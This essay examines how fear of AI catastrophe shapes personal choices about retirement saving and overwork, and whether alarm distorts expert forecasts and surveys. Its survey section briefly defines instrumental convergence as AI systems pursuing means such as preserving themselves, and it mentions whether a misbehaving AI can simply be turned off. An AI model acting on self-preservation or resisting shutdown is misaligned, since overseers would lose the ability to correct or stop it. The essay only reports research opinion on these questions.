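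Does saving nothing follow from a belief like Soares's? If a 37-year-old plans to retire in 30 years and her savings grow by 5% a year after inflation, each dollar she saves today will be worth $4.32 when she retires. The table shows that amount multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe has not happened by then, ignoring ordinary causes of death.

| Belief about the catastrophe | Chance of reaching year 30 | Expected value of $1 saved now |
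|---|---|---|
| 10% per decade, continuing | 73% | $3.15 |
| 50% in the first decade, none afterwards | 50% | $2.16 |
| 80% in the first two years, none afterwards | 20% | $0.86 |
| 50% per decade, continuing | 12.5% | $0.54 |
| 10% per year, continuing | 4% | $0.18 |

The value of saving therefore depends heavily on what she expects after the first decade. If humanity will either die or get the problem under control within ten years, saving is still worthwhile even at a 50% risk. If the risk continues at the same rate, she can expect to get back only about half of what she puts in.

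Even then, she should not necessarily stop saving, because a dollar is worth more to someone who has fewer of them. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. On that assumption, if each dollar saved has an expected value of 54 cents, she should save until her spending in old age would be 54% of her spending now. If she spends $60,000 a year, that is about $32,000. US Social Security will pay an average of about $2,170 a month in 2027, or $26,000 a year, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*. That is less than her target, so she should still save a little. If the hazard were 10% a year, her target would be only $11,000, which Social Security would more than cover, and she could stop saving.

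An employer's contribution can also change the answer. If the employer matches each dollar, her 54 cents becomes $1.08. Tiarsmith estimates that the matching money could grow to about $50,000 over a decade for someone earning $80,000.

Soares said "more than 50%", and if the risk were 80% per decade, the chance of surviving 30 years would be under 1%. His decision not to save is defensible if his figure is well above half and he expects the danger to last. Anyone who thinks he is making a mistake would need to dispute his forecast. His past decade of not saving needs a separate justification, because it depended on what he believed in 2016. His survival since then does not show that the belief was wrong. He has not given up on the future either, and told his interviewer that he does not think the outcome is inevitable and does everything he can to stop it.

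In November 2026 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI discuss it, asked *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026). Both people who replied argued against stopping. One pointed out that even someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years should prepare for surviving, since she would then have decades left to pay for. The table supports this, because a person with that belief has a better chance of reaching old age than someone who expects a 50% risk in every decade. But she could put off saving for two years and then catch up, which would cost her fairly little.

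People who expect AI to go well may also stop saving. Elon Musk predicted that within a decade or two AI would create such abundance that nobody would need to save for retirement. The economist Allison Schrager (2026) disputes this in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*. Standard theory gives Musk some support. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) shows that people should save less if they expect either extinction or explosive growth, because they would either not live to spend the money or be rich without it.

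But this assumes that everyone will share in the growth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a world in which a household's wealth determines how much AI labour it will control. People save far more to get ahead of each other, but because everyone does so, nobody's share changes. According to the paper, its most extreme savings rates probably overstate what real people would do. Someone who thinks that AI will arrive soon and leave the poor behind still has a reason to save more, so short timelines alone do not imply that anyone should stop saving.

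### Believers who turned down $500

In May 2011 four economists ran a rare test of whether people who say the end is near will back that belief with money. Harold Camping, a Christian radio host, had calculated from the Bible that God would take the saved up to heaven on May 21. Everyone else would suffer for five months, and then the world would be destroyed. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone afterwards.

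For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues recruited 27 people outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on the two Sundays before the last weekend. Their analysis excluded a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment and two people who turned out to be observers. For comparison, they recruited 29 members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but their church rejects attempts to name the date.

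Each participant looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather receive in four weeks than a $5 cheque that day. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the participant's choices would count and, if so, drew a ball. A participant who had circled the amount on the ball received a post-dated cheque for it, and otherwise received the $5. Participants had no reason to misstate their preferences, because their choices determined only which of the two payments they got, not the size of either. They also chose in private, so they gained nothing by displaying their faith.

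Of the 23 Family Radio members, 22 preferred $5 now to any amount up to $500 in four weeks, and the other would not accept less than $200. The median Adventist accepted $7, and the Adventists' average was about $20. Augenblick and colleagues used these figures to estimate how strongly the Family Radio members believed. To the median Adventist, $7 in four weeks was worth $5 now, so $500 in four weeks would be worth about $357 now. Someone equally patient who still prefers the $5 must put the chance that the world will carry on at no more than 5/357, or 1.4%, which makes her at least 98.6% confident in the prophecy.

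The researchers also varied how much the belief could cost, by giving some participants a 6% chance that their choice would count and others a 50% chance. This made no visible difference, though a larger sample or larger sums might have revealed one. The researchers had wondered whether true believers would pass up $5 million, but ethics rules stopped them from offering more than $500.

The sample is small and not random. About half of those who read the consent form declined to take part, some because the experiment seemed like gambling or work on the Sabbath. These were probably the stricter believers, so the sample may make the group look less devout than it was. Family Radio members could also have doubted that the researchers would pay, although the Adventists' ordinary choices make it less likely that this explains the whole result.

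The experiment shows that a group's stated certainty was sincere. It does not show that the members reasoned badly about money, because turning down $500 is the right choice for someone who is 98.6% sure that she will never spend it. Where they went wrong was in accepting Camping's date, and the same error led some followers to run down their bank accounts or wind up their businesses. (When the date passed, members of an online forum proposed new ones within hours.)

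The Adventists behaved like ordinary savers even though, on average, they put the chance of Judgment Day within their lifetimes at about 40%. Their behavior seems consistent with that belief, because 40% spread over 30 years comes to about 1.7% a year, or a little over 0.1% in four weeks, which should have added less than a cent to the amount they asked for. A researcher who believes in a 10% annual risk of catastrophe from AI would also look like an ordinary saver in this test, because the risk over four weeks would be 0.8% and she should ask for about four cents more. Over ten years, however, the same belief should lead her to ask for $14 in place of $5, before any ordinary interest. To find out whether AI researchers act on what they say, economists would need to offer them choices that take years to pay out.

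### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The Cold War offers evidence about a fear that lasted for decades and had no fixed date. The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that the threat of nuclear war made Americans less willing to save. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982), he compared private saving in the US over time with measures of the threat such as the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. Private saving was lower when the threat was greater, and the effect was large. But Slemrod did not regard his tests as conclusive, and the results should be treated with caution because the clock moved only occasionally and many other things that affect saving changed over the same decades.

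Slemrod then compared 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984 in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990). He found that a 10% rise in the share of people who thought a world war likely went with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the net private saving rate. This looks too large to be the effect of fear alone. If an extra tenth of the population became afraid and nobody else changed, each newly frightened person would have to cut saving by about 41% of income (assuming equal incomes). Perhaps the rest of the population was also more worried in countries where more people thought war likely. But the countries also differed in other ways, such as their pensions and taxes, and Slemrod could adjust for only some of these differences.

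Better evidence comes from surveys of individuals. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and planned to save less. The link remained after adjustment for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. But an unmeasured trait, such as a gloomy or impulsive temperament, could still make people both expect war and spend their money. Evidence that the same people saved more as their fear declined would be more convincing.

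A longer series of opinion polls gave a more mixed result. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings*, found that expecting war reduced saving in "much of" the period from 1948 to 1993, which implies that the effect was weak or absent at other times.

These studies make it fairly plausible that fear of nuclear war reduced saving, though probably by less than the comparison between countries suggests. They do not show that the people who saved less were irrational. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher. A 50% chance spread evenly over ten years is nearly 7% a year, the same as in a version of Soares's forecast with 50% odds. Yet Americans as a whole went on saving. Some must have expected to survive a war, and others presumably did not act on the odds they gave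 Gallup.

### Salamon's two principles

Besides spending their savings, people who believe in short timelines skip sleep and exercise, drop hobbies, and see less of their friends. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (July 2022), Anna Salamon tried to say when this makes sense. Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and had worked on AI risk since the 2000s. Several people had told her they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency.

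Her first principle is that the time-scale of the emergency matters. Skipping meals, running up credit card debt and calling in favours all borrow from the future. Missing a night's sleep may help someone who has five hours to fix a problem, but a person who wants to do as much as possible over the next year should go to bed.

The second principle is that it matters how well one knows what to do. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage might sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because she knows money will solve the problem. If she didn't know what would solve it, she would do better to maintain her general abilities, curiosity and friendships, even if the emergency were close, because she couldn't tell which of them she would need.

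Salamon's advice on AI depended more on the second principle than on the first. She said she would not be surprised if the most dangerous period came in a couple of years or in more than thirty, but she was fairly sure nobody had an accurate map of how to make AI safe. She therefore wanted people to do the obvious alignment work while keeping up serious hobbies and pursuing their romantic and family goals. She saw more burnout in the field than she thought useful.

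The best challenge in the comments came from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who suggested with little confidence that a high rate of burnout might be optimal. Some people are good enough to be hired if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. For them, it could be best to try the longer week and leave the field for good if they can't sustain it. This would be especially true if many more people will join the field later, making a year of work now worth much more than a year then.

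Salamon agreed that this would be right if a single engineering project determined how safe AI would be and each person's work mattered for only a year or two. She denied that this was the case. A new researcher who stays healthy may be much more productive in two years, which could roughly cancel the advantage of working early. The field was also confused enough to need people who would notice when a project no longer made sense, and she thought people who worked 35 hours a week would usually be better at that.

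Her own history influenced her view. In 2009 she told herself she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because by then so many others would have joined that her share of the effort would be negligible. Thirteen years later she still thought her effort mattered. Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait, because she expected AI soon and thought she could help. The people she consulted thought the decision was sound, and for some years it seemed to be working. She later described a "bleached out depression" in which she found it hard to care about anything, and she traced it partly to that choice. She had decided calmly and carefully, so this may have been an honest mistake about her own psychology that more composure would not have prevented. Some sacrifices are also harder to undo than others. Someone who stops paying into a pension can resume after five years,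 at some cost, but someone who puts off having a child for ten years may no longer be able to have one.

Other readers thought Salamon had overstated how useful ordinary life is. Ben Pace wrote that much of what people do each day, such as watching YouTube or chasing status among their friends, builds no abilities, so they might lose little by giving some of it up. One commenter asked her to explain how an hour spent repairing motorcycles would help more than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. Rob Bensinger, who liked the post, objected to treating AI and daily life as separate subjects, since a parent who wants her children to reach college age has an ordinary reason to work on AI risk. He also thought many people needed the opposite advice because they were asking too little of themselves. Another commenter wondered whether people prone to depression would have neglected themselves in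 any field. The same selection problem affects most evidence about this group.

### When a sprint pays

The disagreement between Shlegeris and Salamon is partly about numbers. Suppose that one researcher works at a steady pace and produces 1.0 unit of useful work a year. Another sprints and produces 1.3 units in the first year, but exhausts herself and manages only 0.6 a year from then on. After *T* years, where *T* is at least 1, the steady researcher has produced *T* units and the sprinter has produced

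1.3 + 0.6(*T* − 1)

The totals are equal when *T* is 1.75 years, so sprinting is the better choice only if the decisive period, in which the work can still affect the outcome, ends before then. After three years the sprinter has produced 2.5 units, compared with 3.0 without sprinting, and after ten years 6.7, compared with 10.

Whether sprinting produces more work overall depends on how likely the decisive period is to end early, which nobody knows. Suppose that the period has the same chance, *e*, of ending after each year. The steady researcher can then expect to produce 1/*e* units in total, and the sprinter 1.3 + 0.6(1 − *e*)/*e*. The sprinter can expect to produce more only if *e* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is one of the more alarming forecasts from a prominent researcher, but it is below that threshold. At that rate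 the sprinter can expect to produce 2.5 units and the steady researcher 3.0.

These results assume, however, that the sprinter's output stays at 0.6 after the sprint, and sprints do not always do lasting damage. If she has one bad year at 0.6 and then recovers fully, she loses only a tenth of a year's work overall, which is little to give up for having more done early in case time runs out. Early work may also matter more, because it shapes what comes later. If work in the first year counts double, the break-even point moves from 1.75 years to 2.5. For the people Shlegeris had in mind, the alternative to working 60 hours a week is not getting the job at all. Salamon answered that they could do something useful elsewhere, which is probably true of many but not all.

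Some of the work facing AI companies in late 2026 also satisfies both of Salamon's principles. One example is protecting training algorithms from theft, as Christiano has urged. Security engineers know roughly how to do this, and the work can be finished. A team that worked long hours to finish in six months would be doing what a calm person with short timelines would choose. The case for long hours is weaker for a researcher working on an open-ended problem with no clear method, even if she is just as frightened and just as right about the date.

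People may also declare emergencies because they like them. A reader who later reviewed *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* admitted being drawn to situations where every move is forced, because an emergency such as a fire leaves no room for awkwardness or doubt. James Lucassen described a related temptation in the comments. Staying up late to work had made him feel virtuous, even though it would obviously harm the next day's work, and he came to see stopping as the real test of self-control. People like this can use short timelines to excuse a way of working they would have chosen anyway.

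## Whether alarm changes what experts predict and report

People usually get the odds of catastrophe from experts, many of whom are alarmed themselves. Their alarm could make their estimates of the danger too high or too low. A frightened researcher may read too much into worrying results, or exaggerate on purpose to make the public act. She may also understate the danger because she expects to be called hysterical if nothing happens.

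An expert's public statements can differ from her beliefs. Fear can raise her estimate of the risk, and the increase is a distortion if she would abandon it when calm. She may also calmly decide to overstate or understate her estimate in public, which misleads everyone who relies on what she says, including colleagues who base their own estimates partly on hers.

### Erring on the side of least drama

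Climate scientists have published numerical predictions for decades, so some can now be checked. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) collects comparisons of real outcomes with projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. In 2007 the Arctic's summer sea ice shrank to well below the IPCC's worst case. Temperatures rose roughly as projected, in the upper part of the range. The clearest overestimates were in the IPCC's first report, which predicted more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred.

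Brysse and colleagues call this pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they demand more evidence for a frightening conclusion than for a reassuring one. They find the same habit in a debate where nobody had anything to fear. In the 1980s, some palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular. If this explanation is right, scientists understate their public estimates out of professional habit, not because of alarm, and do so even when they are alarmed.

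Scientists also have practical reasons to avoid false alarms. In January 1992, NASA researchers found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic holes did open in 2011, after an unusually cold winter.

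When the IPCC was writing its 2007 report, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than models had predicted. The IPCC authors had no reliable way to forecast this, so they assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the same rate, and projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by 2100. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several of the IPCC authors told researchers that they had made the best judgment possible at the time. That may be true, but by leaving out an acceleration they couldn't calculate, they in effect forecast that it wouldn't happen.

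These cases don't show that anyone hid what they believed. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, came closest to claiming this when he suggested in an interview that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the published ones. That is one man's impression, but it is the kind of evidence needed to show that experts are more worried than they admit.

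The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls the evidence for a least-drama bias "weak tea". He thinks the examples show that scientists prefer what they can calculate and should explain more clearly what their predictions depend on. He also points out that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions. In the 2010s a few forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and in 2008 others forecast imminent global cooling. Schmidt says that he and other critics objected to the sea ice forecasts because they lacked physics, not because they feared drama. A fellow scientist who signed as Stefan replied that such forecasters are exceptions. He wrote that most people who take bold positions risk ridicule from colleagues, and that committees that must reach a consensus tend to settle on what most members can accept.

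The comparisons are few, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge, and they are not independent. Faster ocean warming and faster ice loss both raise sea level, so several low projections may come from the same gaps in understanding. The record is good evidence against the charge that the IPCC exaggerated, but much weaker evidence about why some projections were too low. Schmidt's explanation fits the ice sheet case at least as well as scientists' dislike of drama does.

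### Climate deadlines

The public can hear an exaggerated forecast even if no scientist makes one. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that, at the current rate of warming, the world would probably become 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away. Newspapers turned the low end of that range into a 12-year deadline for avoiding catastrophe.

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes how a climate goal turned into a deadline. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Negotiators later expressed the danger as a temperature limit, and scientists converted that limit into a budget of the carbon dioxide the world could still emit. Dividing the budget by current emissions gives the time left, which people understand more easily than degrees or gigatonnes.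 But each conversion hid some uncertainty, and the last one made a gradually worsening problem look as if it would suddenly become catastrophic on a fixed date.

Asayama and colleagues think deadlines can backfire in several ways. Research on scarcity suggests that people who are short of time concentrate on the urgent task, neglect other things and borrow time without considering the consequences. A government short of time might try to extend the deadline by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. This would hold temperatures down for a while without reducing emissions, and somebody would later have to remove the extra carbon. Politicians could also use the language of emergency to justify authoritarian measures. If the date passes without an obvious disaster, people may stop believing climate scientists.

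In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy had already set a shorter deadline, writing in *Nature* that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* returned to the essay in 2020, when the time was up. When such a deadline passes, the people who set it can announce that it is too late or choose another date, as some religious groups do after a failed prophecy. Neither response would be a good guide to policy, because preventing further warming is still worthwhile after any target has been missed.

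The case for deadlines is that they get people to act. In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, Wagner and Samaras call the 12-year deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right", and note that any parent can picture 12 years. Even Asayama and colleagues accept that the deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, and point to the youth climate movement as evidence. They also connect coverage of the IPCC report with the Green New Deal proposal in the US and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. These are real political effects, but declaring an emergency does not in itself cut emissions, and the report might have had some of the same effects without a deadline.

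Experts can argue for urgent action without citing a false date. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* argues that uncertainty about how bad three or four degrees of warming would be is enough to justify cutting emissions. An expert who accepts this has less reason to exaggerate, because her honest estimate already supports the policy she wants.

Some of these objections apply differently to AI, because losing control of a superintelligent system could be a sudden threshold in a way that passing 1.5°C is not. A deadline for preventing it might therefore make sense if anyone knew the date. Nobody does, so a campaign that named a year would run the same risk of losing credibility if that year passed without a catastrophe.

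### What surveys of AI researchers measure

No comparable record of official predictions exists for AI catastrophe, so people often turn to surveys. The largest international survey of AI researchers, led by University College London, asked "What worries you most about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of 3,718 answers were about existential risk and 4.0% about aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were all more common.

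Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios, and the London survey supports that. But it doesn't show that they consider extinction unlikely. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misuse as her greatest worry, because she sees it every week. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median among 1,321 AI researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which is compatible with the London result.

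Probability surveys are also hard to interpret. A minority of respondents gave very high figures, which raised the mean above the median, so a headline can make the same group sound fairly calm or quite alarmed depending on which average it reports. Researchers also choose whether to respond, and many who do may never have thought about the question before. A survey can establish what a profession thinks without showing whether it is right or whether fear contributed to the answers.

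### Why familiar people worry more

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academics who work on machine learning. He asked about concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. People who knew more about it were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

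Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Learning would explain why people who know the research terms are more worried about AI, if those who study the arguments find them convincing. Selection would also explain it, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, while someone who finds the first article silly will probably stop before learning the terms. So would social pressure, because a person who joins a group of worried colleagues picks up their terms along with their opinions, and may keep any doubts private. The correlation therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations.

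The safety researchers in the sample could account for most or all of the link between knowledge and worry. They made up about 9% of respondents, and most came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the study. When asked on a five-point scale whether they agreed that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. That gap implies a correlation of about −0.42 between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated. If being a safety researcher also had a correlation of 0.55 with knowing about instrumental convergence, which seems plausible, the two correlations would produce the −0.23 that Field found (−0.42 × 0.55), even if knowledge and worry were unrelated within each profession.

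The survey also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning concepts. A sceptic who reversed Field's argument and used this result to claim that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works would have no better evidence than Field, for the same reasons.

Researchers could test the explanations by randomly assigning people to learn the arguments. Field ran a small version of this test, giving each participant one of four short passages: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. He found no significant difference between the groups in how their opinions changed. The result counts against the idea that a few minutes of alarming prose will change an expert's mind, but months of study might.

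A live argument seems to have had more effect on a different audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on why superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and could match the answers of 89 people. Among those 89, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

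The change is smaller than those medians suggest. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of the 40–60% range to the middle of the next one up. With ranges this wide, a few people changing their answers can move the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with a frightening title, so their starting estimates are weak evidence of the public's.

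The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Before the talk, familiarity with the subject was not significantly correlated with people's estimates. Afterwards, more familiar people tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25), the opposite of what Field found.

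Learning, selection and social pressure could also have contributed to the change. Newcomers had more to learn from the talk than experts, who had probably heard the arguments already. People who had just listened to a speaker predict human extinction may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The researchers also didn't measure fear, so the survey can't show whether the audience was frightened or simply persuaded.

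### Do probabilities creep upward?

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, says fear has raised estimates of doom inside the AI safety community, including her own. In 2023 she put the chance of the worst outcomes at 20% to 40%, and she later felt it was more like 60%. She attributed some of the rise to AI progress and politics, but most of it to feeling scared and powerless every day. She suspects the same has happened to people who have thought about the danger for longer.

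Elmore also thinks strong libertarian instincts explain some of the highest estimates. She thinks some people in the field could justify regulating a technology only if it were almost certain to cause disaster, so they need a P(doom) above 90%. One reader disagreed, saying that people in the community they knew commonly say even a 1%, 5% or 10% risk deserves to be taken very seriously. Elmore herself thinks 5% is more than enough to justify seeking a pause.

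People rarely admit that fear has raised their own forecasts, so her account is useful evidence that it can happen. But she can't be sure how much of the rise came from fear, and she is even less able to judge this for other people. To show that estimates gradually rise across a community, researchers would need repeated forecasts from the same people and a record of what they had learned in between.

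The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has published successive forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, though not of the probability of doom. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked with the group, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland drifted towards later dates during 2025 and then "snapped back" to earlier ones in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A steady rise in fear would not explain why the dates first moved later.

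### How AI forecasts have fared

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, but rarely about current facts. Podcast guests are an unusual sample of experts, but if the same is true more widely, checking old forecasts should help settle at least part of the argument.

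The best known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted for 2025. By mid-2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70% to 90%.

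Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) called it strikingly plausible that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written with substantial help from Claude, rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade.

Cautious forecasters have made large errors too. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions from 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the first 38 of the 172 questions to be resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

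| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold-level result in July 2025 | Expected slower progress |
| Experts, 2022: 8.6% chance of the same | Gold-level result in July 2025 | Expected slower progress |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Expected faster progress |
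| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI | Expected slightly slower growth |
| *AI 2027*: China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by then | Wrong |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: openly available models fade | Three to six months behind the best by mid-2026 | Wrong |

The experts' better result on AI may have had little to do with alarm. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where fast progress would be good news, and their forecasts there were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. A general tendency to expect rapid change in one's own field would explain both results.

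Forecasters who expected AI to develop more slowly than in *AI 2027* have also reconsidered. FutureSearch studied the scenario's models in 2025 and concluded that superhuman programmers would arrive later. Its forecasters found the scenario farfetched at the time, but a year later they thought many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

Forecasters' grades of their own predictions need careful reading because they depend on what is measured. AI Futures Project originally published an incorrect graph of the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. Progress was 66% as fast as the line on that graph, but 104% as fast as the group's model implied when plotted correctly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive gave similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs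 to all three, so they may agree partly because they reflect his intuitions. The group acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, and says it mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

By December 2026, progress in mathematics had gone far beyond the result that forecasters in 2022 thought so unlikely, and this progress was part of the reason for Paul Christiano's alarm that autumn. But the most important predictions remain unsettled. Aschenbrenner's date and the takeoff predicted in *AI 2027* are still ahead. Elon Musk's forecast of human-level AI by the end of 2026 has less than a month left, and people may disagree about whether it has come true because they define human-level AI differently.

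Even perfect forecasts of AI's abilities would settle only part of the argument about danger. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the 0.12% given by the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters. The gap was much smaller in the 2022 tournament, where experts gave the mathematics result about 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. On that question alone, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. This is a reason to trust the experts about the speed of progress, but a person can expect powerful AI soon without expecting it to kill anyone.

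The 2022 tournament also allowed a more direct test of whether alarm makes people worse at forecasting in general. If it does, those who gave high estimates of existential risk should have done worse on the questions that have been resolved, but the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. However, a high estimate does not necessarily reflect fear, and many of the questions were about slow trends that simple extrapolation predicted at least as well as individual forecasters did. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, which may be too late to be useful to people who believe in short timelines.

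## Distress, guilt and scrupulosity

A frightened expert may forecast as well as a calm one and still make bad decisions about her own work. She might go over a finished report for the fifth time, or read AI news until two in the morning because stopping would feel negligent. Psychologists have studied similar behaviour in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and their explanation suggests how a reasonable moral concern could lead to work that helps nobody. Surveys have found a good deal of distress among climate scientists and people who work on AI risk, but very few researchers have studied whether this distress makes their judgment worse.

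### What scrupulosity is

People with OCD have unwanted thoughts that keep coming back (obsessions) and do things to relieve the distress (compulsions). In scrupulosity, the obsessions are about sin or moral failure. *From Doubt to Direction* (Mathews and Sarawgi, 2025), a review for clinicians who treat young people, translates the word as "fearing sin where there is none" and reports that between 5% and 33% of people with OCD have these symptoms. About 2% of adults have OCD, so between one adult in 1,000 and one in 150 would have clinical scrupulosity.

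Scrupulosity isn't always religious. The psychologist Jedidiah Siev gives the example of someone who obsesses about being a bad person after failing to recycle a sheet of paper. He also notes that compulsions can be entirely mental, such as replacing a bad thought with a good one, so other people may not notice them. *Understanding And Treating Scrupulosity* (2017) acknowledges that some specialists consider it a separate condition from OCD.

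Suppose a researcher publishes a test of whether AI models deceive their users, and later worries that she made a mistake in it. If she is conscientious, she checks the code, publishes a correction if necessary and goes back to work. If she is scrupulous, she keeps worrying even after finding no mistake. She checks again the next night and asks three colleagues whether she has misled the public, and each time she feels better for an hour. Someone with ordinary anxiety might dread what AI will do to her family without thinking she would be to blame for it. Someone with burnout would be exhausted, and might no longer care much whether the test was right. A person can have more than one of these problems, and years of scrupulous checking could plausibly lead to burnout.

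Clinicians have to distinguish scrupulosity from sincere devotion, which can also involve a lot of prayer and confession. Mathews and Sarawgi suggest looking at whether fear drives the behaviour, whether it goes well beyond what the person's own community expects, and whether it interferes with the rest of her life. In one study they cite, about 70% of people with scrupulosity said that their symptoms had damaged their religious observance or their relationship with God, compared with about 32% of people with other forms of OCD. Another found that scrupulous people often concentrate on minor details of their faith and neglect more important parts. Yet about 20% of people with scrupulosity believed that the symptoms enhanced their religious experience. A researcher could similarly believe that guilt improves her work when it is making it worse.

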